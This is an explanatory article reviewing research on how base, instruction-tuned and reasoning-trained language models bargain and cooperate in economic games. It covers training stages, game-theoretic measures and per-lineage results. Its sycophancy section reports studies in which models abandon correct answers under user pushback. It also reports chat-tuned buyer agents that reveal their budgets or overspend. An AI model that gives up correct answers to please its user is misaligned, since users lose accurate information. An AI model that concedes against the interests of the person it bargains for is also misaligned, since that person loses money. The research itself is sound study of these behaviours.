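# How base, chat-tuned and reasoning-trained language models differ as bargaining counterparties

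## What are the three kinds of model, and how is toughness in bargaining measured?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece (a token) at a time by estimating which piece is likely to come next. Researchers first had these models play economic games to see how closely their choices resembled people's. Firms now also use them to bargain. Walmart uses negotiating agents from the company Pactum to handle small contracts with thousands of suppliers, as Liang and Xu note in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), and in some markets models now bargain on both sides of the deal.

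How a model bargains may depend on how far its developer has trained it. A base model has learned only to predict text. A chat-tuned model has had further training to follow instructions and, usually, to give answers that people prefer. A reasoning-trained model has learned, through rewards on tasks with checkable answers, to write out long working before it answers. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, make nearly the same distinctions, separating pretrained base models from those that developers then adapt towards narrower goals such as following user requests or reasoning to correct answers.

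### The training stages

A lineage is a series of checkpoints that all start from one base model. The clearest public example is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute released the checkpoint from every stage of training. Comparing models within a lineage is cleaner than comparing two unrelated products, since the size and pretraining data stay the same while the later training changes.

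Pretraining, the first stage, trains a base model only to predict the next token of text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for this stage. Given the first half of a haggling transcript, a base model continues it in whatever way its training data make likely, because the training objective does not reward helpful, fair or correct answers. However, the later part of Olmo 3's base training, a further 100 billion tokens, deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces, so a recent base model has already seen a good deal of assistant-like text.

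In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate example answers. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 was trained on roughly 2.3 million of them. Other models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote many of these answers, and a model trained on them can pick up those models' habits.

Preference tuning trains a model on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's choices between answers and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. This stage often trains a model to be agreeable. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, however, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answers from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a very small one, so the pairs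 mostly rewarded better reasoning.

The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model writes several answers to one prompt, a checker scores each, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In Olmo 3, answer *i* with reward *r*ᵢ gets an advantage of *r*ᵢ minus the average reward of its group. If four answers to a maths problem score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, so the right answers get +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. Maths answers score 1 or 0, code must pass tests, and instruction-following answers must meet every constraint in the prompt. Chat answers have no such check, so a second language model grades them from 0 to 1.

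DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the purest case of reasoning training. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained it from a base model without supervised fine-tuning, rewarding only a correct answer and the required format, with equal weight. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward did not depend on another player, a fair split or closing a deal, so any effect on bargaining would be a side effect.

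Finished products don't fit these categories cleanly. DeepSeek-R1 went through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning and two of reinforcement learning, with preference-based rewards for helpfulness and safety added only in the final 400 of the last round's 1,700 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains in a later revision that rule-based rewards come first to build up fragile reasoning skills, and learned preference rewards become workable once those skills are solid. Chat models can also go through reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 Instruct, the chat version, was trained this way on about 172,000 prompts, compared with about 105,000 for the reasoning version. The three kinds therefore differ in which training they emphasize, and a gap between a chat product and a reasoning product can seldom be attributed to a single training stage.

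### Reasoning that does not come from training

A model can also write out its reasoning because someone asks it to. This is called chain-of-thought prompting, and it doesn't change the model's weights. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used it with GPT-4o, a chat-tuned model from OpenAI. They had the model list a set number of reasoning steps before stating its choice in a game, and prompted it again whenever it gave the wrong number of steps.

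A reasoning-effort setting lets the user of a model already trained to reason turn long reasoning on or off, or set how much of it the model may write. Li and Shirado switched on "extended thinking" in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a budget of 6,144 tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with high reasoning and with none. Liang and Xu tested reasoning effort separately from their main comparison.

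Published comparisons often group these cases together. Li and Shirado compare "reasoning" with "non-reasoning" models in four families, but the pairs differ in kind. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are differently trained checkpoints, so comparing them helps show the effect of training. The Claude pair is one model with reasoning switched on or off, which helps show the effect of writing out the reasoning when training stays fixed. Li and Shirado assumed that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 share a foundation, based only on their close release dates.

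### The games and their predictions

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate than if none do. The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player case. In Li and Shirado's version, two players each hold 100 points and choose at the same moment whether to keep them or give them to the other player, who receives double. Each player ends with 200 points if both give and 100 if both keep. If only one gives, the giver ends with nothing and the other player with 300. Keeping earns a player 100 more points whatever the other does, so self-interested players are predicted to keep their points in a single round.

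The public goods game extends this to a group. Four players hold 100 points each and either contribute them all to a common pot or keep them. The pot doubles and the four share it equally. Suppose three contribute and one keeps. The pot doubles from 300 to 600, so each player's share is 150. The contributors end with 150 each and the free-rider with 250. If the fourth player had also contributed, the pot would have doubled from 400 to 800 and everyone would have ended with 200. The free-rider would have had 50 points less, and the group would have had 100 more.

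| Other players who contribute | Points for a player who contributes | Points for a player who keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Keeping earns 50 more points in every row, so nobody is expected to contribute in a single round. When the game is repeated, players can respond to a defection later, which can make cooperation worthwhile. Even in the single-round games, Li and Shirado tell the model that future interaction is uncertain, so a model that contributes has not necessarily made a mistake.

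In the dictator game, one player decides how many of 100 points to give to a partner who cannot affect the outcome, so the game involves no strategy. A self-interested player is predicted to give nothing, and the amount given serves as a measure of generosity.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of 100 and the other accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A self-interested responder accepts any positive offer because it is better than nothing, so a proposer who knows this offers the smallest possible amount. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) give the same prediction for the classical game in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, but let their models trade offers for up to eight rounds. This makes it a real negotiation, in which the responder can make counteroffers and a player who expects to make the last offer has an advantage.

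In price bargaining, each side has a reservation price, the worst price it would still accept. For a seller, this may be the item's cost, C, and for a buyer, the budget, B. If B is above C, any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and B − C is the surplus they have to divide. If B is below C, the right outcome is to walk away.

When both sides know all the values, the standard theory is Ariel Rubinstein's alternating-offers model of 1982, in which delay reduces the value of a deal and the split depends on how patient each side is. If δ₁ is the fraction of its value that a deal keeps for the first proposer when agreement slips by one round, and δ₂ is the same fraction for the responder, the first proposer's equilibrium share is (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂). With both fractions at 0.9, that share is about 0.53. If the responder is less patient, with δ₂ at 0.8, it rises to about 0.71.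 The two sides agree in the first round because both can work out how the bargaining would end.

The result is less neat when limits are private. A buyer who can pay 50 gains by acting like one who can pay only 40, so the seller has reason to doubt a buyer whose limit really is 40. Holding out can show that a limit is tight, so delay can be rational and some worthwhile deals fail. The benchmark for such games is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's, given beliefs that it updates sensibly after every offer. Liang and Xu computed one for a game in which the buyer privately knows the demand for a product and the two sides must settle both quantity and payment. They scored nine models against it. Most haggling tests have no such benchmark and report only who got how much.

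### The measures

Take a buyer with a budget of 50 and a seller with a cost of 30, neither of whom knows the other's limit. The surplus is 20. If they settle at 44, the buyer's surplus share is (50 − 44) / (50 − 30) = 0.3 and the seller's is 0.7. A tougher buyer in the same bargain might do much better, or might leave with nothing:

| | Soft buyer | Tough buyer, deal | Tough buyer, no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
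| Buyer's opening offer | 42 | 22 | 22 |
| Buyer's last offer | 44 | 36 | 33 |
| Buyer's total concession | 2 | 14 | 11 |
| Seller's first and last price | 48, 44 | 48, 36 | 48, 38 |
| Final price | 44 | 36 | none |
| Buyer's surplus share | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |

The opening offer shows how much room a player leaves itself. Liu and colleagues divide the buyer's first offer by its budget, which gives 0.84 for the soft buyer and 0.44 for the tough one. A ratio near 1 means the buyer opened by offering almost its whole budget. A concession is a move from one's last offer towards the other side's position. Small concessions indicate toughness only when the opening offer was ambitious. The soft buyer in the table conceded only 2, the least of the three, because it started close to where it finished.

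The deal rate is the share of negotiations that end in agreement. Liu and colleagues calculate it only over cases where the budget exceeds the cost, because the rate means little when no deal was worth making. A high rate can still include bad deals. The models in Liang and Xu's study reached agreement 98.9% of the time, yet the weakest tier accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of negotiations.

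Average surplus share depends on whether a failed negotiation counts as zero or is left out. If failures count as zero, a buyer who takes 0.7 of the surplus on each closed deal must close more than three in seven negotiations, about 43%, to earn more than a buyer who closes every negotiation at 0.3. Liu and colleagues report both the buyer's share on completed deals and an average reward that counts failed negotiations as zero.

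The simpler games provide two more measures, the cooperation rate and the lowest acceptable offer. The cooperation rate is the share of decisions in which a model takes the action that helps the group but leaves itself worse off. Li and Shirado ran each model 100 times on each game. In the dictator game, where the model chooses a number, they averaged the fraction it gave away. For the ultimatum game, they asked each model for the lowest offer it would accept, from 0 to 100, which shows how it would respond to any proposal.

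### Low cooperation, toughness and skill

A low cooperation rate is not a reliable sign of a hard bargainer. A strictly self-interested player contributes nothing to the public pot, but as a responder in the ultimatum game it accepts 1 point out of 100. A player with a strong sense of fairness contributes to the pot and turns down an offer of 20. Li and Shirado class the ultimatum game as a punishment game, in which a responder with a high minimum gives up points to enforce a norm. Toughness in haggling differs from both cooperation and punishment. It means holding out for a larger share, whether from greed, a sense of fairness or an instruction in the prompt.

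Toughness is different from skill, which is better measured by the average payoff over all negotiations, including failed ones, provided the model stays within its own limit. Bianchi and colleagues told one copy of GPT-4 to be cunning and to insult its opponent, then had it play second against an ordinary copy in their multi-round ultimatum game. It won 82% of the games that had a winner, but its average payoff was about 49 dollars out of 100, much the same as that of an ordinary GPT-4 in the same seat. Its tactics had also produced more games in which nobody got anything, and the win rate excluded ties. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained had a similar problem for part of its training. Its opening offers fell to a low point, sellers walked away, and the deal rate dropped to its lowest of the run.

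A surplus share also depends on both players, since one side gets whatever the other doesn't. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained took 0.84 of the surplus from a Qwen seller of the kind it had trained against, but 0.41 from a GPT-5.4 seller.

### Two rival hypotheses

One hypothesis is that reasoning makes models tougher. A model that works through the payoffs will find that keeping beats giving in every row of the table above, and might also notice that it need not accept the first price on offer. Li and Shirado call the pattern "calculated greed", a phrase from a study of people by David Rand and colleagues, in which those who decided faster cooperated more. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also found that reasoning models free-rode much more than conventional ones in public goods games where players could join an institution that punishes free-riders. Li and Shirado suggest this happens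 because reasoning techniques descend from programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. That is speculative, and it fits DeepSeek-R1-Zero badly, since its rewards came from maths, code and logic problems with no opponent. Both studies also measured cooperation, so the claim that reasoning models are tougher hagglers needs separate evidence.

The other hypothesis is that instruction tuning makes models softer bargainers, because developers reward the obliging answers that users like and the habit carries over to counterparties with opposed interests. Li and Shirado explain the generosity of chat models this way. Liu and colleagues describe chat-tuned buyers that gave in within a few turns, disclosed their price limits or overspent to close a deal, and they blame a bias towards politeness and empathy. Some of this could be incompetence, since ordinary tuning gives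 a model little practice at keeping a budget secret. Liu and colleagues also had no pretrained model for comparison. Their "untrained base model" is Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, which is chat-tuned, so the softness could have been present before instruction tuning.

Instruction tuning could soften a model's bargaining and reasoning training could then toughen it. Within a single lineage, softening would appear as a drop in opening demands and surplus share from the base model to the chat-tuned one, and toughening as a rise once reinforcement learning on checkable tasks begins. Most studies measure the gap between a chat model and a reasoning model, which could arise because the reasoning model grew tougher or because it had less of the training that softens. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing both models with a base model.

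## How do base models play economic games?

A base model continues whatever text it receives. Given the rules of the prisoner's dilemma and a request to choose, it may write a choice, but it may also write more rules, an exam answer or a paragraph about game theory. Researchers therefore have to write the prompt so that a move is the most likely continuation. How they write it affects the result, which matters when comparing a base model with a tuned one.

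### Getting a move out of a base model

One way to test how base models play is to write the game up as a transcript. Binz and colleagues did this for their dataset, Psych-201. Each entry holds one person's whole session in an experiment, including the instructions, every trial and every response, with double angle brackets around the responses. At each opening bracket, the model gives a probability to what the person actually did, and the score is the negative logarithm of that probability. Lower scores are better, so a model that gave 50% to the person's choice scores 0.69 and one that gave 80% scores 0.22. The model writes nothing, and the transcript always continues with the person's real response, so a bad prediction in round two doesn't affect round three. In a real negotiation, a bad offer would affect everything after it.

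A forced choice compares the probabilities of a few action words. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, used this method on 120 pairs of base and tuned models. After the dialogue they added an unfinished line of JSON, a standard data format, that stopped where the decision belonged. They then read the probabilities of words such as "accept" and "reject" and rescaled them to sum to one.

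Rescaling can mislead when a model puts little probability on the decision words. If it gives 4% to "accept", 1% to "reject" and 95% to other words, the forced choice records 80% acceptance. Shapira and colleagues therefore dropped any pair in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on the decision words. Base models met this threshold only with the right format. When the prompt ended in a plain "Answer:" instead of the JSON, the probability on decision words fell from about 90% to below 10%, so results from this method describe how base models complete one kind of document.

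The third method lets the model write a rationale and then pick an action. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, had copies of each model play one another this way for 200 rounds. This is real play, because a model's own moves become part of the history it sees later. However, base models have had little training in making a choice follow from a rationale, and the results leave some doubt about how much they weigh the payoffs, because their cooperation rates were close to what choosing labels at random would produce. In a public goods game, base models contributed 59.8% of the time when each contributed unit returned 0.8 to every player, and 57.2% of the time when it returned 0.4. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, their cooperation stayed between 53% and 54% however much a gift was worth to the others.

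Base models don't choose entirely at random, though. In a game where one volunteer is enough to earn everyone a benefit, they volunteered 80.6% of the time when the cost of volunteering was an eighth of the benefit and 70.2% when it was seven-eighths. Two of the seven base models also cooperated 6 to 8 percentage points less when they could see forty past rounds instead of two, so some respond to history. With forty rounds visible, the base models cooperated more on average than their tuned versions.

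### Predicting what people do

Psych-201 is the largest comparison of base and tuned models on human behaviour, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses from hundreds of experiments. Binz and colleagues tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, and the base model predicted people better than its tuned counterpart in almost every direct comparison. The gap, measured as Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores), averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Both gaps are small (researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect), but they are consistent across model families and sizes.

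The gap widened with each generation of Qwen, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people. For instruction-tuned models it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

The scoring punishes confident answers when people's choices vary, but greater confidence alone doesn't explain why tuned models score worse. Binz and colleagues found that tuned models' top choices also matched human choices less often. Further training doesn't always make models worse at predicting people. Centaur, which was trained on human choices from an earlier version of the dataset, predicted people better on new tasks than the model it started from, with an average *d* of 0.28. The training objective evidently matters more than whether a model receives further training.

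Economic games are a small part of Psych-201. Binz and colleagues label seven of the newly added studies as economic games, including repeated two-player games, a public goods game, a large set of matrix games (in which a table gives the payoffs for each pair of choices) and several tasks on social decisions. None appears, from its description, to involve haggling over a price. They report that the gap appears in every domain and is widest in reasoning and psycholinguistics (the study of how people process language), but their text gives no average for economic games.

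A single average might not mean much, because tuning seems to affect prediction differently in different games. Shapira and colleagues used two of the same human datasets. The base model predicted people better in 81 of 94 pairs on the repeated two-player games, but the tuned model did better in 57 of 71 pairs on the matrix games, which people played only once.

Their other tests come closer to bargaining. One used 1,788 decisions by people who accepted or rejected offers in an alternating-offers game based on Rubinstein's model. Another used 1,182 decisions in a price negotiation where buyer and seller each had a private valuation. With the unreliable pairs excluded, the base model predicted the decisions better in 75 of 79 pairs for the first game and 25 of 26 for the second.

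The base models had this advantage only once the players had a history. In round one the tuned models were ahead, by 61 pairs to 32 in the alternating-offers game and 39 to 33 in the price negotiation. From round two the base models led by 82 to 4 in the alternating-offers game and 56 to 1 in the price negotiation. Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning makes a model favour behaviour that people approve of. That works for a first move or a textbook game, but people who have dealt with each other for several rounds also bluff and retaliate.

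Even the better models predicted human decisions only moderately well. In the alternating-offers game, the base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.45 with human decisions, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation. The tuned version's correlation was −0.03. The people in both bargaining games played against language models that appeared under human names, so their decisions may differ from those they would make against another person.

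Predicting human choices is different from bargaining like a human. Suppose 60% of people accept an offer of 30 out of 100 and 40% refuse. A good predictor gives "accept" a probability of 60%. If the same model plays by always choosing its most likely word, it accepts every time and never reproduces the 40% who refuse. The tests also ask only for a reaction to someone else's offer, so a model can do well on them without naming a price, justifying it or hiding a limit.

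### The cooperative override in the prisoner's dilemma

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, examined the internal workings of a base model to see whether it leans toward cooperating or defecting. Most of their experiments used four chat-tuned models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B (the last number is the size in billions of parameters). Two copies of a model played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both earned 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other got nothing. The prompt told the model that it was a rational agent whose goal was to maximize its own total.

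The researchers measured how far play was from the game's Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player gains by changing only its own action. In a single round, the equilibrium is mutual defection. If each player cooperates in a share *p* of the rounds, its frequencies of cooperating and defecting both differ from their equilibrium values by *p*. The distance is the square root of the sum of the four squared differences across both players, √(4*p*²) = 2*p*. It ranges from 0 for constant defection to 2 for constant cooperation.

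| What the prompt asked for | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action alone | 0.04 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, then an action | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Private reasoning, then an action | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 1.34 |

When asked for only an action, the three larger models cooperated in every round of every run, while Llama-3-8B cooperated about 2% of the time. With chain-of-thought prompting, Llama-3-70B switched completely to defection. Both Qwen models also moved towards defection, but their results varied a lot between runs. The models played even more erratically after reasoning privately.

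The single-round equilibrium is a questionable standard for a repeated game with no stated end. In this game, two copies of a model that kept cooperating earned three times as much as two that kept defecting.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos traced where the choice came from with a technique called the logit lens. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which adds to a running list of numbers. The lens converts that list into word probabilities after any layer, as if it came from the last one, and they used it to compare Cooperate with Defect. In the chat-tuned Llama-3-8B, the reading favoured Defect through the first 24 of 32 layers. It then surged to 0.952 in favour of Cooperate at layer 30 and fell to 0.393 at the last layer. They call the late surge a cooperative override.

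They applied the same lens to the base version of Llama-3-8B. The lens's reading passed 0.60 by layer 13, peaked near 0.99 at layers 27 and 28 and never fell back. They conclude that the pull towards cooperation was already present after pretraining and that instruction tuning restrained it. They suggest, only as an interpretation, that the model absorbed this pull from the mostly cooperative tone of human writing. If they are right, tuning made this model less cooperative, which counts against the idea that instruction tuning makes models accommodating.

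The evidence on the base model is thin, however. The model never played a round, and its readings come from an earlier set of prompts that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos later replaced. On those earlier prompts, the chat-tuned model's surge peaked at about 0.80, not 0.952. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos say the contrast between the two models doesn't depend on the prompts, but they report no base-model reading from the new set.

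Another weakness of the lens is that, like any forced choice, it compares only two words. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let the chat-tuned model continue one of these prompts freely, it wrote "Please respond with your answer" and gave no action. A reading of 0.99 for the base model could therefore be a strong preference between two words that it was unlikely to write next.

They also claim that the last-layer reading matches how much each model cooperates under chain-of-thought prompting. Their results contradict this. Llama-3-70B had the highest last-layer reading, 0.821, but its distance under chain-of-thought prompting was 0.00, which means it always defected. They describe that 0.00 as full cooperation, apparently by mistake.

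There is better evidence that the late signal can steer a choice. Fixing the strength of one direction in the chat-tuned Llama-3-8B's layer 22 activations at different values moved its probability of cooperating anywhere from 0 to 0.925. However, deriving the direction again from new prompts gave a different one that barely changed the choice. These experiments did not include the base model.

### The words on the actions

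The constant cooperation of the larger models depended on the words Cooperate and Defect. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the prompt in steps, keeping the payoffs the same or rescaling them in a way that leaves the equilibrium unchanged. These are the cooperation rates when the prompt asked for an action alone:

| Version of the game | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
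| Named as the prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same, without the stated equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Neutral task, original action words | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral task, rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Neutral task, Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

When Circle and Square replaced the usual words, the larger models' cooperation dropped to between 36% and 52%, and the late surge disappeared from the readings of Llama-3-8B. That model's defection depended just as much on wording, since it cooperated far more when the prompt didn't name the game. In six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, the three larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time.

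The original prompt also gave the equilibrium in the sentence "Nash: both defect, but mutual cooperation is Pareto optimal". Pareto optimal means that no other outcome would make one player better off without hurting the other. A model could defect because the prompt contained the standard answer. Removing the sentence hardly changed the results, as the second row shows, so it probably doesn't explain the behaviour of the tuned models. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report neither this check nor a test with Circle and Square for the base model. The base model's high reading might show a tendency to cooperate, or just a habit of continuing this kind of text with the word Cooperate.

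Cooperation also depended on the counterparty. When any two of the larger models played each other and gave only an action, both cooperated throughout. When Llama-3-8B played in either seat, the distance fell to between 0.07 and 0.09, or roughly 4% cooperation. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call this contagion, although every game had only two players. The larger models were responding to a partner that kept defecting, so their cooperation was conditional.

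### Haggling in free text

No published study appears to have had a base model haggle in free text, making offers, arguing for them and deciding when to settle. Some studies use "base" in a different sense. *AgreeMate* (Chatterjee, Miller and Parepally, 2024) compares "base LLaMA models" as buyers and sellers of second-hand goods, but its own fine-tuning starts from an instruction-tuned model and it lists the others as baselines, so "base" probably means the untouched version of a chat model. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) uses the word for Gemma 4 models before the study's own reinforcement learning. Three of those models closed 94–100% of their deals and wrote an unreadable message in at most 0.2% of turns, which would be surprising for models that had only been pretrained.

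*INA* (2023) starts with a pretrained model, GPT-2-medium, but uses supervised fine-tuning on negotiation dialogues before the model bargains. *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (2023) excludes base models because it requires players to be, at minimum, chatbots.

A practical reason for this is that a base model continuing a haggling dialogue is likely to write the other side's lines too. A researcher could stop the text at the next speaker's name and insert a real opponent's reply. The prompt could include examples from the Craigslist negotiation dataset that Chatterjee and colleagues used, which contains more than 6,000 dialogues between people. The model's bargaining would then partly reflect the examples, so the researcher would need to vary them.

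Without such a test, nobody knows whether a base model makes ambitious opening offers, reveals its price limit or concedes quickly, or whether instruction tuning makes it a softer bargainer.

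## Does instruction and preference tuning make models softer?

One argument that tuning makes models softer is that it teaches them to please their users, and the habit carries over to opponents. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) argue in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that such a model has a built-in incentive to concede too early, or to accept the other side's framing of the deal, even when holding out would get it a better deal. They offer this as one possible explanation, separate from reasoning errors, for early concessions and a pull towards equal splits. However, they compared two finished models, so their trials can't show which stage of training produced the behaviour.

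The argument works only if tuning makes models agree more with their users and this tendency carries over to opponents. There is good evidence for the first claim, at least on some tests, but almost none for the second.

### Where agreement with the user comes from

Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter or side with its user sycophancy, and they usually blame preference tuning for it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by testing the checkpoints from every stage of three open lineages: Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. They used three tests:

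- In the pushback test, the model answers a maths or medical question and a user disputes the answer with growing force. The score is how often the model drops a correct answer for a wrong one.
- In the opinion test, users describe themselves and their views, then ask the model to choose between two positions. A model with no bias towards the user would side with them half the time.
- In the advice test, a second language model judges whether the reply to a personal question validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

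On every test, each SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as its preference-tuned successor. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. SFT had its clearest effect on the advice test, raising the score from 52.9% to 83.9% in Olmo 3 and from 47.5% to 74.5% in Tülu 3. Olmo 3's largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came after preference tuning, during reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

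In the pushback test, by contrast, the base model dropped correct answers more often than its SFT version in all three lineages (78.4% against 60.5% in Olmo 3). Of the three tests, this one looks most like haggling, because the model has to hold a position under pressure. But a base model's change of answer may mean little, because in ordinary writing people who are told "that's wrong" often apologize and change their answer. Yang and colleagues also had to filter out many malformed replies from the base models.

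To see which training data might be responsible, Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates answers agreeing with the user from answers that don't, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every lineage came from SFT. The method worked less well for Olmo 3, where pushing the activations along this direction barely increased sycophancy. Preference-tuned language models wrote much of the SFT data, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so people's taste for agreement may have entered through those models.

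In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of preference tuning in one of the same lineages. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly and challenged each of Olmo 3 7B's answers with 11 different prompts, such as "Are you sure?". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points from SFT to DPO. Their test used open-ended questions and escalating rebuttals, some with citations, and the SFT model already gave way 60.5% of the time, which may have left less room for DPO to raise the rate.

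Blank and colleagues traced the rise to the models that wrote the preference data. Preferred and rejected answers agreed with a view the user had expressed at the same rate, about 6%. But in nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, and the larger model gives way to pushback 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Because DPO rewards the difference between the two models, the trained model seems to have picked up the larger one's tendency to give way along with its better answers.

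When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the model gave way 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, it gave way 0.6% of the time, far less often than the SFT checkpoint. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the log ratio of the two teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the student's rate. DPO slightly lowered the rate in Tülu 3, whose preference pairs came from a mixed pool of models. Retraining Tülu 3 on pairs from the two Qwen models more than doubled the rate.

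A habit of conceding could spread the same way, through answers unrelated to bargaining. The effect of preference tuning on haggling would then depend on who wrote the pairs. This is a guess, because Blank and colleagues tested only factual questions.

### From users to opponents

Agreeing with a user is different from conceding to an opponent. A model may please its user by giving up a correct answer, and it loses nothing by doing so, but conceding on price loses money for the user it is bargaining for. A model trained to please its user might therefore bargain harder, especially if the user asked for a low price.

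The habit could still carry over if a test puts the opponent's offers where a user's messages normally appear. The model has learned to be agreeable to whoever writes there, and the format would not identify the writer as an adversary.

None of these studies tests whether models that give in to pushback also concede more when bargaining. Yang and colleagues and Blank and colleagues didn't have their models negotiate, and Albayaydh and Zhao present the connection as a hypothesis. A direct test would challenge the same checkpoints on their correct answers and also have them haggle against a fixed opponent. If the hypothesis is right, the checkpoints that give up more correct answers should also concede more on price.

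### Cooperation in seven lineages

The best evidence on how tuning changes behaviour in games comes from *CoopShift*, in which Liu and colleagues compared 21 checkpoints from seven lineages. Each lineage has a base model, an SFT version and a later version that they call aligned. The aligned version was trained with DPO in four lineages and with RLHF in two. The last training stage of the seventh, DeepSeekMath, was reinforcement learning for mathematics, so its aligned version is not really a preference-tuned model.

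The models played seven games in 84 payoff settings. Five of the games give every player the same two choices. Two of these are the public goods game and the volunteer's dilemma, in which one volunteer can benefit everyone at a personal cost. The other three are new:

- In the donation game, a three-player prisoner's dilemma, each player can pay to help the other two. In one setting everyone ends with 2.6 points if all give and 2 if nobody does, but a player always saves 0.6 by not giving.
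- In the common-pool game, three players draw on a resource that yields less per unit as they take more.
- In the assurance game, a joint project pays more than a safe option, but only if enough players join.

The sixth is a trust game in which an investor decides whether to hand over money and two trustees decide whether to return some of it. The seventh is the traveler's dilemma, in which players name an amount instead of choosing between two actions.

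The prompt for the 200 rounds of self-play gave a 99% chance of another round after each one and told the models to maximize their long-run points. They could see either the last two rounds or the last forty. These are the average cooperation rates with forty rounds visible:

| Game | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Common pool | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Donation | 54% | 14% | 10% |
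| Volunteer's dilemma | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance | 87% | 76% | 78% |

Both the SFT and aligned models cooperated less than the base models on average in all five games and in the trust game. They also reacted more to payoffs. When the return on a public contribution fell from 0.8 to 0.4 per player, a line fitted to the results dropped by 2.9 points for base models, 9.8 for SFT models and 10.5 for aligned models. Cooperating less was not a better strategy, though, since groups of tuned models earned fewer points on average than groups of base models in the public goods and donation games.

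The averages hide very different lineages. This table gives the rates for two of the games, again with forty rounds visible:

| Lineage | Donation: base | SFT | Aligned | Public goods: base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 2% | 0% | 1% | 10% | 7% | 13% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 100% | 10% | 5% | 100% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 96% | 9% | 4% | 99% | 36% | 4% |
| InternLM2 7B | 42% | 31% | 35% | 37% | 39% | 46% |
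| Nemotron-Cascade 8B | 1% | 4% | 3% | 16% | 53% | 41% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 89% | 14% | 6% | 98% | 38% | 30% |
| Zephyr 7B | 48% | 27% | 15% | 48% | 54% | 89% |

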